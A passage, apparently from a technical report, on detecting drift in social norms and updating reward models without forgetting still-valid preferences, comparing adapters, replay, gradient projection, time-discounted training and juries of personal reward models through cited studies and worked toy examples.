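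Testing many questions at once produces more false alarms. In 2025, the Broadcasting Standards Authority could compare results for 26 words with those from 2021. It found 16 significant changes, while chance alone would produce one or two at a 5% threshold. If annotators periodically rejudge a fixed "anchor set" of 500 preference pairs, about 25 pairs would cross that threshold even if norms had not changed. The developer should therefore collect fresh votes on the flagged pairs before training on them.

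A developer should also compare each survey wave with the one closest to when the reward model's training labels were collected, not just with the previous wave. Gallup's figure for support of same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 69% in 2024, then declined in small steps to 65%. Fox 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) gives a sample of about 1,000 people for the latest wave. If the earlier waves were about the same size, the first drop is only about one standard error, but the whole fall is nearly three. A developer who looked only at the latest step could miss a change that took place over several years.

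### Choosing the questions

Change shows up soonest in pairs on which people are nearly evenly split. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the share of people who prefer one response moves from 50% to 56%, the reward gap changes by 0.24. The same size of change lowers a 95% share only to about 93.7%. With 1,000 judgements per wave, the shift from 95% is about 1.2 standard errors, compared with 2.7 for the shift from 50%. For monitoring, a developer should keep some of the near-even pairs that Chang and Chen filtered out. These pairs may need more votes because people are less consistent on hard choices.

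The anchor set also needs control pairs that no change in manners should affect, such as two replies, one with an obvious arithmetic mistake. If votes on the controls shift as well, the annotators have probably become less careful or understood the task differently. The New Zealand survey has no such controls, but its results varied by word. A generally stricter panel could explain why 15 of the 26 repeated words became less acceptable, but not why opinion on the F-word hardly changed or why "mental", used as an insult, became more acceptable.

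Each question should specify who is speaking to whom, and where, because norms can change in one setting and not in another. A pair that tests only whether *du* is polite would average over directors, shop assistants and strangers on a tram. Using several prompts for each norm also helps the developer distinguish a change in the norm from a change in one word.

A fixed set can't include words or issues that arise after it is created. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, reports that the 2021 survey replaced eight of its 31 words. The 2025 survey replaced five more. The regulator also asks people to name unacceptable words that are missing from the list, and 28% of respondents did so in 2025. This is an easy way to find candidates. But replacing a word ends the series of measurements for it. Four of the five expressions that the regulator dropped in 2025 were Māori or Samoan,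 so the new survey can't show whether New Zealanders' views of them have changed.

A change in norms takes longer to detect on rare topics unless the developer deliberately samples them. If one request in a thousand concerns how to address a director, 1,000 pairs drawn from ordinary use will include about one. The developer could wait years for enough votes to notice that *du* had become the preferred form.

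A national survey may include too few people from a small group to detect changes in that group's norms. Pacific peoples were the least accepting of strong language in New Zealand, and they made up 7% of the weighted sample, or roughly 105 people. With that many in each wave, their opinion on an evenly divided question would have to move by about 14 points before the developer could distinguish the change from chance. A shift of that size among Pacific peoples alone would move the national figure by only one point. To detect a six-point change among them as reliably as among New Zealanders generally, the developer would have to recruit about as many Pacific people as it recruits for the whole national sample.

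## How can a reward model learn new judgements without losing those that still hold?

Once new votes confirm that a norm has changed, the developer has to update the reward model. Training on the new pairs usually corrects their scores, but it is hard to do this without making the scores of other pairs less accurate.

### How an update spreads

A toy reward model with two parameters and invented numbers shows the problem. It computes

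score = f × (general formality) + t × (use of a title).

The letter that uses the director's title has the value 1 on both features, and the letter that says *du* has 0 on both, so the reward gap between them is f + t. A courteous refusal is more formal than a curt one, but neither contains a title, so the gap between them is f. Suppose f = 1 and t = 0.39. The letter with the title then scores 1.39 higher than the one with *du*, as in the Stockholm example. The courteous refusal scores 1 higher than the curt one, so it has a 73% chance of being preferred.

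The developer now trains on the new votes about the letters until the gap reaches −1.39. Both features contribute equally to that gap, so each training step changes f and t by the same amount. Their sum has to fall by 2.78, so each falls by 1.39, leaving f = −0.39 and t = −1.00. The model has learned the new norm exactly, but it now also ranks the curt refusal above the courteous one, although nobody voted on refusals.

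A better solution was f = 1 and t = −2.39, which gives the letters the same gap of −1.39 and leaves the refusals' gap unchanged. Both solutions fit the new votes equally well, so the training process needs other evidence that courtesy still counts.

### What each remedy stores, costs and protects

Plain sequential fine-tuning, which continues training on the new pairs alone, needs the fewest resources. It stores only the current model, and its only protection for old judgements is to keep training short and the updates small. The clearest example of how badly this can go comes from robotics. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score a robot's movements. In one simulation, a robot arm had already learned to close a drawer, and the researchers fine-tuned its reward model on 200 artificial preferences for closing it from the right. The new model gave high scores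 to only a narrow range of movements. A robot trained on those scores avoided the left side, as intended, but might push the table instead of closing the drawer.

Their remedy is the low-rank adapter. The developer freezes each layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that the layer computes

output = Wx + BAx.

In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the weight matrix W has 65,536 numbers. With the rank of 16 that the researchers used, the adapter's matrices A and B together have 8,192. B starts at zero, so the model's scores are unchanged when training begins. The developer stores the adapter as a small file alongside the old model and can undo the update by removing the adapter.

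Marta and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of preference data. In all 12 comparisons, robots trained with the adapted reward model did better on the original task than robots trained after plain fine-tuning, and in eight they also followed the new preference better. Some differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A real four-legged robot that had to follow a person succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with the adapter and 10% with plain fine-tuning. Another method reached 75%, but with more near-collisions.

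An adapter limits how the model can change, but it contains no information about which judgements still hold. Scores can change even though the old weights are frozen, because the adapter adds BAx for every input. An adapter trained only on the Stockholm letters could still reverse the ranking of the refusals. The robot experiments also added a preference to an unchanged task, whereas a changed norm makes part of the old task wrong. Marta and colleagues warn that adapters may not be enough when a model needs large changes.

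Replay mixes old pairs with the new ones, which supplies the missing information directly. In the toy model, votes on refusals would keep f near 1 and force the change into t. The developer must keep the old dataset, and every update needs computation to train on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which concerns repeated rounds of preference collection and training, describes two ways to do this: reuse all the data each time, or draw a sample from every round so that the total stays constant. If each annual round has 50,000 pairs, the tenth update uses 500,000 pairs under the first scheme and 50,000 under the second, with only 5,000 from each year.

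Marta and colleagues included replay, which they call co-training, in their comparison. It preserved the original task better than plain fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 cases. The adapter preserved it better than replay in 11 of the 12, but replay followed the new preference more closely than the adapter in seven. They add that a developer adapting someone else's model may not have the original data.

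Replaying pairs from the original training is also risky, because reward models readily memorise their training pairs and performance can collapse on a second pass over the same data. For this reason, some developers make only one pass. A memorised pair also does little to prevent forgetting. If the model already scores the pair's winner 5 points above its loser, the loss gradient with respect to that gap has a size of only 1 − sigmoid(5), or about 0.007, and it stays small until the update has removed most of the gap. By then, the model may already have reversed its ranking of similar pairs that it never memorised. It would be safer to hold some old pairs out of the original training and replay those first.

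A penalty on weight change needs no old pairs. The developer keeps a copy of the old parameters and minimises

loss on new pairs + λ × (sum of squared changes in the parameters),

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. In the toy model, this doesn't help much. The penalty treats f and t alike, so they still fall together, and a penalty strong enough to leave the refusals in the right order also stops the letters short of their new gap. If it halts the update halfway, the letters are tied and the courteous refusal's lead has shrunk from 1 to about 0.3.

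A penalty can do better in larger models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of restraining training. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters as a reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, using labels from a smaller model. They then tested it on two other datasets about helpfulness. The restraint was meant to preserve general abilities from pretraining, not earlier preference judgements, so the evidence on forgetting is indirect.

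| Training method | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Adapter of half the rank | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Blending with the starting weights | 75.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Penalty on weight change | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Penalty on change in internal states | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

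The last method, which the researchers propose, penalises changes in the model's internal representation of each reply but lets the weights change freely. It needs a frozen copy of the starting model during training, and training took about 14% longer. Weak penalties worked better than strong ones. The method failed in one case, with a model from another family, whose accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 56.8%, below the 59.4% of the smaller model that had supplied the labels.

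Gradient projection uses old pairs in a different way. The gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. At each step, the developer computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs and another from a batch of old ones. If the two point in broadly the same direction, training uses the new gradient as it is. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, training uses

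g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / |g_old|²) × g_old,

which removes the part of the new gradient that would raise the loss on the old batch. In the toy model, f slips slightly below 1, the old refusals begin to pull it back, and from then on the projection cancels any further fall in f. Training continues on t alone and ends close to the better solution.

Like replay, this requires the old dataset, and it adds a forward and backward pass on old pairs at every step. Its advantage over replay is that the developer doesn't have to choose a ratio of old pairs to new ones. But the rule removes only one direction per step, based on a small batch, so an update can still damage old judgements outside that batch.

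### An image reward model brought up to date

The nearest real case is *HPSv3++* (2026), which uses new judgements from human annotators to update an image reward model, HPSv3, so that it can judge the output of a newer generator, Alibaba's Qwen-Image. The update responded to a change in the images rather than in the annotators' norms, and the paper lists cultural context among the things its labels do not cover.

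Qwen-Image produced six pictures for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst picture, once for how well it matched the prompt and once for how good it looked, and each best-and-worst pick gave one preference pair. About 212,000 pairs remained after cleaning.

The researchers moved HPSv3 to a newer base model with about 8 billion parameters. They trained all the parameters on 191,466 of the new pairs, using gradient projection with the 285,000 pairs in HPSv3's old training set as the reference. One pass took about two hours on eight high-end graphics cards, so annotation is probably a bigger obstacle than computation for an update of this size.

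| Version | Old test (%) | New test, appearance (%) | New test, match to prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on the newer base model | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After the projection stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After a further stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

In the projection stage, accuracy rose by 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new tests and fell by 1.1 points on the old one. Projection may not be the reason the loss was so small, because the paper reports no control that fine-tuned the same model on the same pairs without it. The researchers made a single pass at a very low learning rate, and plain fine-tuning under those conditions might have caused just as little forgetting.

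The gains also depend on the starting point. The original HPSv3 already scored 74.5% and 73.3% on the new tests, so moving to a newer base model lost about as much accuracy on appearance as the projection stage regained. Part of that loss may come from the data cleaning, in which the researchers discarded a pair when both the original HPSv3 and a language model disagreed with the annotators. This removed some of HPSv3's mistakes from the test as well as the training data.

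The further stage is harder to interpret. It trained only a small part of the model, on labelled pairs and unlabelled images from four generators of differing quality, and accuracy on the old test rose by ten points. According to the main text, the labelled pairs came from the new dataset, but according to the caption of the training diagram, they came from the old one. If the caption is right, some of the gain is due to replay. This stage also taught the model to rank images from different generators, which may encourage it to recognise the generator instead of judging the image, the same shortcut as in CulturalFrames.

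The finished reward model helped in practice. The researchers trained Qwen-Image once with the old reward model and once with the new one, and 12 annotators who compared the results on 100 prompts chose the new version 77.5% of the time. That comparison covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much projection contributed.

### When a protected label is out of date

All the remedies that use old data assume that the old labels are still right, but after a norm has reversed, some of those labels are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, swapping the preferred response in a pair reverses the direction of the loss gradient, so projecting the new gradient to avoid conflict with the old one removes the correction for that pair.

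Let Δ be the title's lead over *du*, and let v be the gradient of that lead with respect to the model's parameters. For this one pair of letters, the gradients of the loss are

old label, title preferred: −(1 − sigmoid(Δ)) × v
new label, *du* preferred: sigmoid(Δ) × v.

Both are multiples of the same list of numbers, with opposite signs. At the old gap of 1.39, the old label gives −0.2v and the new one 0.8v. Their inner product is −0.16|v|², the squared length of the old gradient is 0.04|v|², and the ratio is −4. The projected gradient is therefore

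0.8v − (−4) × (−0.2v) = 0.8v − 0.8v = 0.

The model learns nothing from the new vote, whatever the value of Δ, because the two opposite vectors always cancel. This follows from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

In practice, a reference batch contains many pairs, and most have nothing to do with titles. If the gradients of these unrelated pairs are at right angles to v, the update loses a fraction equal to the outdated pairs' share of the old gradient's squared length. A share of one tenth weakens the push towards *du* by a tenth, which only slows the update, but a share of nine tenths leaves little of the push. A developer who builds a small reference set to protect good manners could easily end up with a share close to nine tenths.

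Replay has a milder version of the problem. If the data contains equal numbers of old votes that split 80 to 20 for the title and new votes that split 80 to 20 for *du*, the gap settles at zero. Giving older votes less weight is one response. A penalty on changes to the model's parameters also hinders the reversal, because it discourages every large change. An adapter trained only on new pairs avoids the conflict because it does nothing to protect old judgements, including those that still hold.

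The developer therefore has to remove superseded labels from the protected data before training. The anchor set shows which norms have changed, but the old training data may hold thousands of other pairs whose labels depend on them. Searching for titles would find some of these pairs, but it would miss a letter that avoids addressing the director, as polite Swedes often did, by asking whether it might be possible to see the accounts. The search would also find pairs that should stay. If both letters use a title and one is rude, the old label is probably still right.

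To find the rest, the developer could fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on only the new pairs and list the old pairs whose order it reverses. Some will be listed because their labels are outdated, and others because the copy has forgotten judgements that still hold, like the refusals in the toy model. Only people can tell the two apart, so the developer would send the listed pairs back to annotators, which should cost much less than re-annotating the whole dataset.

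Cleaning the new data can cause a similar failure. The filter in *HPSv3++* is a sensible check for careless annotation if preferences are stable. In Stockholm, the old reward model would favour the title, and a language model trained on older text probably would too. The filter would then discard the votes for *du* and keep those against it.

### Training on the disagreements

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that concentrates training on pairs the old model does not already rank correctly. The study dealt with differences between countries rather than changes over time. It adapted a general reward model to each of seven countries, using ratings that people there had given to chatbot replies in English.

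The method has two steps. It first keeps only those pairs in which the general model gives the locally preferred reply a probability below a threshold, 0.5 in the basic version. It then multiplies each remaining pair's loss by

weight = min(e^((r(winner) − r(loser)) / β), 1),

where r is the general model's score and β controls how sharply the weight falls. If the general model puts the local winner only 0.1 points behind, the weight is 0.90 with β = 1. If it puts the winner 3 points behind, the weight is 0.05. The researchers reason that small disagreements are more likely to reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones may be annotation errors or extreme views.

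The next table gives average accuracy for a small general model. Oh and colleagues report the first two columns of figures. The last column can be calculated from those two, because the general model's own accuracy shows how many of the pairs it agreed with.

| Training method | All local pairs (%) | Pairs that contradict the general model (%) | Pairs that agree with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6 | 0 | 100 |
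| Plain fine-tuning on all pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 | about 87 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | about 36 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | about 92 |
| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 | about 78 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | about 88 |

Every method that learned more of the disagreements lost more of the shared judgements, except that the tuned version did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on both, with an overall advantage of only 1.3 points. With a larger and newer general model, Tülu 3, the tuned version scored 61.8%, plain fine-tuning 62.9% and weights alone 63.0%. All three are close to the untrained model's 62.6%, so there was little improvement for any method to make.

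The choice of pairs seems to matter. The small model's accuracy was 63.7% when the researchers used their filter, and 60.3% when they selected the same number of pairs at random and weighted them the same way. They also tested the adapted models on opinion surveys from four countries, where the match with national answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. They had picked those four because the method had already done well there, but Australia's score still fell slightly.

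A developer could apply the same method over time, with last year's reward model in place of the general one. The Stockholm numbers are a reason for caution. The old model gives *du* a 20% chance, so the filter keeps every vote for *du* and removes every vote for the title. Because the remaining votes are unanimous, nothing in them stops the gap at −1.39, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This may partly explain why filtering alone did so much damage in the experiment.

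Weights alone have the opposite effect. With β = 1, a vote for *du* has a weight of e^(−1.39), or 0.25, and a vote for the title has a weight of 1. The 80% who prefer *du* then contribute 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the 20% who prefer the title contribute 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The old model's scores therefore cancel the new panel's preference, and the gap settles at zero.

When a single unconfirmed label strongly disagrees with the reward model, it is reasonable to treat the label as a likely error. But after a norm reverses, correct labels will also strongly disagree with the model. If repeated votes have confirmed the change, the developer should give those labels full weight and keep the minority's votes in the data.

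### Tests before the new scores go into use

The acceptance tests should start with held-out pairs about the changed norm. The developer should compare predicted shares with actual votes, not just check which output wins. If the panel split 80 to 20 in favour of *du*, a model that gives *du* a 99% chance ranks the outputs correctly but overestimates its support. That error matters when someone combines the score with another or uses it to train a generator.

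To check judgements that should have stayed the same, the developer needs both the old and the new model's scores on pairs whose votes did not change. Overall accuracy can also hide losses here. The fall of 1.1 points on the old test in *HPSv3++* could mean that about 1% of the pairs became wrong, or that 10% became wrong while 9% became right. Suppose that on 500 unchanged pairs, the new model gets 20 previously correct rankings wrong and corrects 12 others. The net loss of 8 pairs could be chance (its standard error, calculated as for returning annotators, is about 5.7), but the 20 newly wrong pairs are still worth reading. If 15 of them are refusals, the developer has found the same damage as in the toy model.

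The update should also carry over to related cases that were not in the training data. Even if the new pairs all come from office letters, the model should score *du* correctly in a shop or a doctor's waiting room. It should also keep its earlier judgements where the norm did not change, as among Swedish speakers in Finland. An ordinary held-out sample doesn't test either requirement, because it comes from the same kinds of letters as the training data.

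Results from Le and colleagues show how misleading such a sample can be. The ordinary adapter scored 75.7% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing, although both datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness. The weak training labels explain only part of the drop, because a model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also fell, from 79.3% to 61.0%. The datasets differ in many ways, including the annotation procedures and the length of preferred replies, which averaged 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The experiment didn't isolate which difference caused the drop, and it involved no change of norms. But a developer who trains on this year's office letters and tests on more of them is relying on the same kind of evidence, which in this experiment didn't predict accuracy on the second dataset.

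The scale of the scores needs its own test. Training depends only on differences in score between outputs for the same prompt, so an update can add 2 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without affecting the loss. These shifts don't affect best-of-N selection, which compares outputs for one prompt at a time, but they can cause errors when the system uses a fixed threshold. If it withholds any reply that scores below 0.5, for example, a shift can make it withhold good replies or release bad ones, even if every ranking is correct.

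The spread of the scores can also change. *HPSv3++* reports the standard deviation of scores within groups of images before and after the projection stage. It rose from 2.79 to 5.63 for images from Qwen-Image, but only from 3.53 to 3.65 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. A wider spread may mean that the model now detects differences it used to miss, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

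A change in the reward's scale causes trouble when a system adds the reward to another score. If one candidate leads by 1.0 on the reward and trails by 1.5 on a separate safety score, the safer candidate wins. If the update doubles the reward gap to 2.0, the less safe candidate wins, although neither model has changed its ranking. Dividing all the rewards by two would restore the balance for Qwen-Image but upset it for Stable Diffusion.

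The developer can check for this by keeping a fixed set of prompts and outputs and scoring it with both models. If the scores have shifted or stretched evenly, rescaling them is enough. If they have changed by different amounts for different kinds of request, the developer should reset the thresholds and weights using human judgements, asking people directly whether a reply is acceptable and how they would trade courtesy against safety. In the final version in *HPSv3++*, scores also depend on a number representing how far the generator has progressed in reinforcement learning. For identical Stable Diffusion images, raising that number from 0 to 1 widened the spread of scores from 0.72 to 1.05. With a frozen generator, the developer would have to choose one value and keep it, or the scores would change even though the images and norms had not.

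## How should judgements from different dates be combined?

A developer can remove outdated labels if a norm changed at a known date. Many norms change gradually, though, so last month's labels are slightly out of date and last year's are more so. Because there are fewer recent labels than older ones, the developer has to decide how much each should count.

### How far back to go

Suppose the share of Swedes who prefer *du* is near 50% and rises by 2 percentage points a month, and the developer collects 100 independent judgements each month. The simplest estimate of today's share is the average of all votes from the last w months, known as a sliding window. Those votes are on average (w − 1)/2 months old, so the estimate is too low by

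staleness = 2 × (w − 1)/2 = w − 1 points.

Chance adds a standard error of 5/√w points. The typical total error (the root-mean-square error) is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors.

| Window | Staleness (points) | Sampling error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 months | 2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 12 months | 11 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

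Votes from the last three months give the best estimate. Using a full year gives twelve times as many votes as using the last month alone, but it more than doubles the error.

Two points a month is very fast. American opinion on same-sex relations moved 47 points in 32 years, or about 0.12 points a month. At that speed, the best window would be about 15 months, with a total error of about 1.5 points. The developer doesn't know the speed in advance, but a moderately wrong guess adds little error. Someone who expected 1 point a month would choose a four-month window, and if the true speed was 2 points a month, the error would be 3.9 points instead of the 3.5 from a correct guess.

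### Discounting old judgements

A three-month window counts a three-month-old vote in full and ignores one that is a day older. With exponential discounting, the developer reduces a vote's weight gradually, multiplying it by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for every month of its age. With γ = 0.5, this month's votes count fully, last month's count half and those from the month before count a quarter. Given a long enough history, the total error in the *du* example is again 3.5 points, so discounting doesn't beat a well-chosen window when drift is steady.

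Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to preference pairs. They start from the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which scores depend on the date t:

P(A preferred to B at date t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

Fitting separate scores for every date would need many votes at each one. Instead, they fit only the scores for the present date T and give older pairs less weight:

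loss = sum over pairs of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log sigmoid(r(winner, T) − r(loser, T))].

The exponent is zero for the newest pairs, so they get full weight. With γ = 0.95, a pair about 14 time steps older gets half that weight, and as γ approaches 1 the loss approaches the ordinary unweighted loss.

Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, doesn't train a reward model, however. It is a form of direct preference optimisation, so it replaces each score with

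τ × log(probability the generator gives the output / probability its starting version gave it),

where τ controls how far the generator may move from its starting version. Minimising the loss then changes the generator's own parameters. A developer who wants to keep the generator fixed can stop one step earlier and minimise the weighted loss over the parameters of a reward model. This requires only a date for every judgement and one extra multiplication per pair. Son and colleagues derive their method from this reward-model loss, but they only tested the version that trains the generator.

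In the Stockholm example, replaying as many old votes as new ones left the two forms of address tied. If the old votes are a year older and γ is 0.95 per month, each old vote counts 0.54 times as much as a new one, and the reward model gives *du* a 59% chance of being preferred. If they are five years older, the chance is 77%. Discounting therefore reduces the flipped-label problem but doesn't remove it, and the problem is worst for recent changes.

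### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the trained generator can be than the best one for current preferences. The limit falls with the fourth root of the number of judgements, so sixteen times as many would halve it. It rises with the square root of the total drift, so four times as much would double it. If preferences never changed, sixteen times as many judgements would cut the limit for standard methods to a quarter instead of a half.

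The proof covers generators whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and it assumes that the data cover those features and every time step. The developer must also know an upper limit on the total drift, because that limit determines γ. The New Zealand surveys showed that past rates of change are a poor guide to that limit.

More history doesn't necessarily help either. The proof caps the number of judgements per time step, so the total grows only as time passes. If norms move at a steady speed, drift grows in proportion to time, and the limit rises. In the *du* example, the error with a sliding window also stays at 3.5 points or more however many months the developer waits, unless more people vote each month.

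### Tests with simulated drift

In these experiments, Son and colleagues simulated drift instead of observing real changes in annotators' judgements. They spread preference pairs from existing datasets over 100 time steps, changed the source of the labels partway through, and tested at step 101. They mostly used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs for which the generator's implied score was higher for the preferred output. Because this measures ranking, not the text that users would receive, the results are more relevant to reward models than they might appear.

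In the sudden-change experiment, the labels for 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies came from one reward model up to a certain step and from another afterwards. When the switch came at step 81 and the two models disagreed on every pair, 80% of the training labels contradicted the test labels. Ordinary training learned the old preferences. Discounting older labels with γ = 0.95 gave the last 20 steps about 65% of the total weight and kept accuracy above 50%. Its advantage over ordinary training was as large as 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. Discounting made little difference when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.

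For gradual change, the researchers used survey answers that moved from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over the middle third of the period. Discounting gave accuracies above 60%, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. Writing the date into each prompt, so that the generator could learn the trend itself, hardly helped. In another test, labels moved gradually from favouring helpful replies to favouring safe ones, and discounting gained more than 10 points. (The printed formula runs this blend backwards, presumably by mistake.)

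Choosing γ seems fairly easy in simple cases. In a small artificial problem with eight parameters, accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window short enough to exclude the old preferences eventually did equally well, but took more training steps. But for sudden changes in the helpful-or-safe data, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change. For example, a change at step 80 gives γ = 0.77, which almost eliminates the earlier labels. A developer would rarely know that date when choosing γ.

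Discounting old votes also performed as well as ordinary training on a dataset without drift, so it may be a reasonable precaution when nobody knows whether preferences have changed. But that dataset had thousands of pairs, and losing old votes would do more harm for a norm with only a few hundred pairs.

### Does every norm need the same discount?

A single γ discounts votes on courteous refusals as fast as votes on *du*. Suppose opinion on refusals is steady and refusals also receive 100 votes a month. A twelve-month window would then give an error of 1.4 points for refusals but 11.1 for *du*. A three-month window would reduce the error for *du* to 3.5 but double the error for refusals to 2.9. The developer would do better to use a different window or γ for each norm, chosen using the anchor set.

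How much weight older judgements should get also depends on why people's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that giving more weight to recent choices suits legitimate changes of mind, whereas inconsistent answers call for training methods that tolerate noise. If people are just inattentive, discounting their older answers makes it harder to average out their mistakes. If annotators grow tired over a long session, their most recent answers may be the least reliable.

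Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested a system that forgets selectively. It uses a small reward model of about 100,000 parameters to choose between replies from frozen language models. The user rates only the chosen reply, so the system never learns how the user would have rated the others. It therefore has to try replies that it is unsure about, especially after a user's preferences change. It chooses the reply with the highest value of

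predicted rating + 4 × user's recent prediction error × uncertainty about the reply.

Each rating normally lowers the system's uncertainty about replies with similar features. If its prediction was off by more than its recent average error for that user, the system raises the uncertainty again, but only for replies with features like those of the one just rated. Later training on new ratings corrects the predictions themselves.

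The test used ratings by 1,500 people of replies from 21 language models. To simulate drift, the researchers reversed every rating from half the people, so that their favourite replies became their least favourite. With selective forgetting, the system achieved an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 without it. The best sliding window achieved 0.560, barely above the 0.542 from choosing at random. Uniform discounting did about as well as no forgetting or worse, depending on its strength. When nobody's ratings changed, the system scored 0.681, almost the same as the 0.684 from always choosing the highest predicted rating.

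This test doesn't quite match the argument for selective forgetting. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who starts to want longer answers but still values accuracy. But the test reverses all of a person's ratings, which changes both preferences at once. It therefore shows that it helps to forget some people's old preferences while remembering everyone else's, but it is weaker evidence about forgetting one norm while keeping the others. The test also leaves out close choices, because it uses only the 18.5% of conversations that had four replies with widely differing ratings.

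### A jury of personal reward models

A single reward model gives one score that blends everyone's judgements, however its training data are weighted. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead proposes giving each annotator a personal reward model and having a jury of these models vote on the outputs of an unchanged generator. As norms change, the developer recruits new annotators and adds their models to the jury pool.

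Training a full reward model for each person would need far too many judgements. The proposal avoids this with reward bases, a small set of scoring functions that everyone shares. A person's score for an output is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (basis 1) + w₂ × (basis 2) + … + w_K × (basis K).

Only the weights differ between people. This approach comes from *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalising language models. It learns the bases from many users' preferences, then needs only a few interactions to fit weights for a new user. The toy reward model for the Stockholm letters has the same form, and its two bases are formality and use of a title. An annotator from the early 1960s might have weights of 1 and 0.39, and a later one 1 and −2.39. Both value formality equally, but the later one dislikes titles.

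The developer first learns the bases and the original annotators' weights together, from a large set of preference pairs that records who gave each judgement. Training fits both to make the observed votes as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the resource-intensive step, and the developer plans to do it once.

When a request arrives, the generator produces a varied set of candidates. Each juror's reward model ranks all of them, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose the candidate the user receives. The vote adds little computation because the bases score each candidate only once. With six bases, each juror's score then takes six multiplications and a sum.

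To update the system, the developer asks new participants a few of the original questions and fits their weights while holding the bases fixed. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit sensible even if someone's few choices are perfectly consistent.

The developer would need to ask new participants in Stockholm about refusals as well as forms of address, even though nobody's opinion on refusals had changed. If the participants only compared letters with a title to letters with *du*, the fit would give both bases the same negative weight, and the new jurors would misjudge refusals, just as the fine-tuned toy model did.

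### Juries from three centuries

Because nobody can survey future annotators, Freedman simulated past ones. Freedman set by hand how much weight people in each period would typically place on six moral dimensions from a modern psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Three quarters of the simulated 16th-century annotators were traditionalists, with average weights of 1.2 on authority and −1.0 on equality. In the 21st-century group, 70% were progressives, with average weights of −0.4 on authority and 1.2 on equality. The 20th-century group was half traditionalist and half liberal.

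Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote 78 answers to moral questions. Two separate runs of the same model rated every answer on each dimension from −2 to +2. Each simulated annotator made 20 choices between pairs of answers, with random errors following the Bradley–Terry formula, and the system estimated the annotator's weights from those choices. On three new questions, the estimated weights ordered 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true weights for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

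Freedman then drew juries of 30 and had them choose among ten answers to each question, repeating the draw 200 times. Freedman counted the rankings under four voting rules. Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Borda gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. The table shows the most frequent winners.

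| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No | Extend the vote in steps | Yes, without conditions | No (plurality, instant runoff); extend the vote in steps (Borda, Copeland) |
| Is marriage a lifelong union headed by the husband? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

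On women's rights, the mixed jury's answer depended on the voting rule. The single-century juries mostly chose the same answer under every rule, so the rule seems to matter more when jurors disagree widely. Using a single reward model also implies a voting rule, since earlier work, as Freedman notes, proved that training one on everyone's pooled preferences amounts to using Borda. Freedman favours instant runoff for the main system because language models often produce several nearly identical candidates, and under plurality these would split the votes of jurors who agree.

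The mixed jury also shows what happens when a developer never retires old judgements. Two thirds of its members came from earlier centuries, and it supported punishing witches under all four rules.

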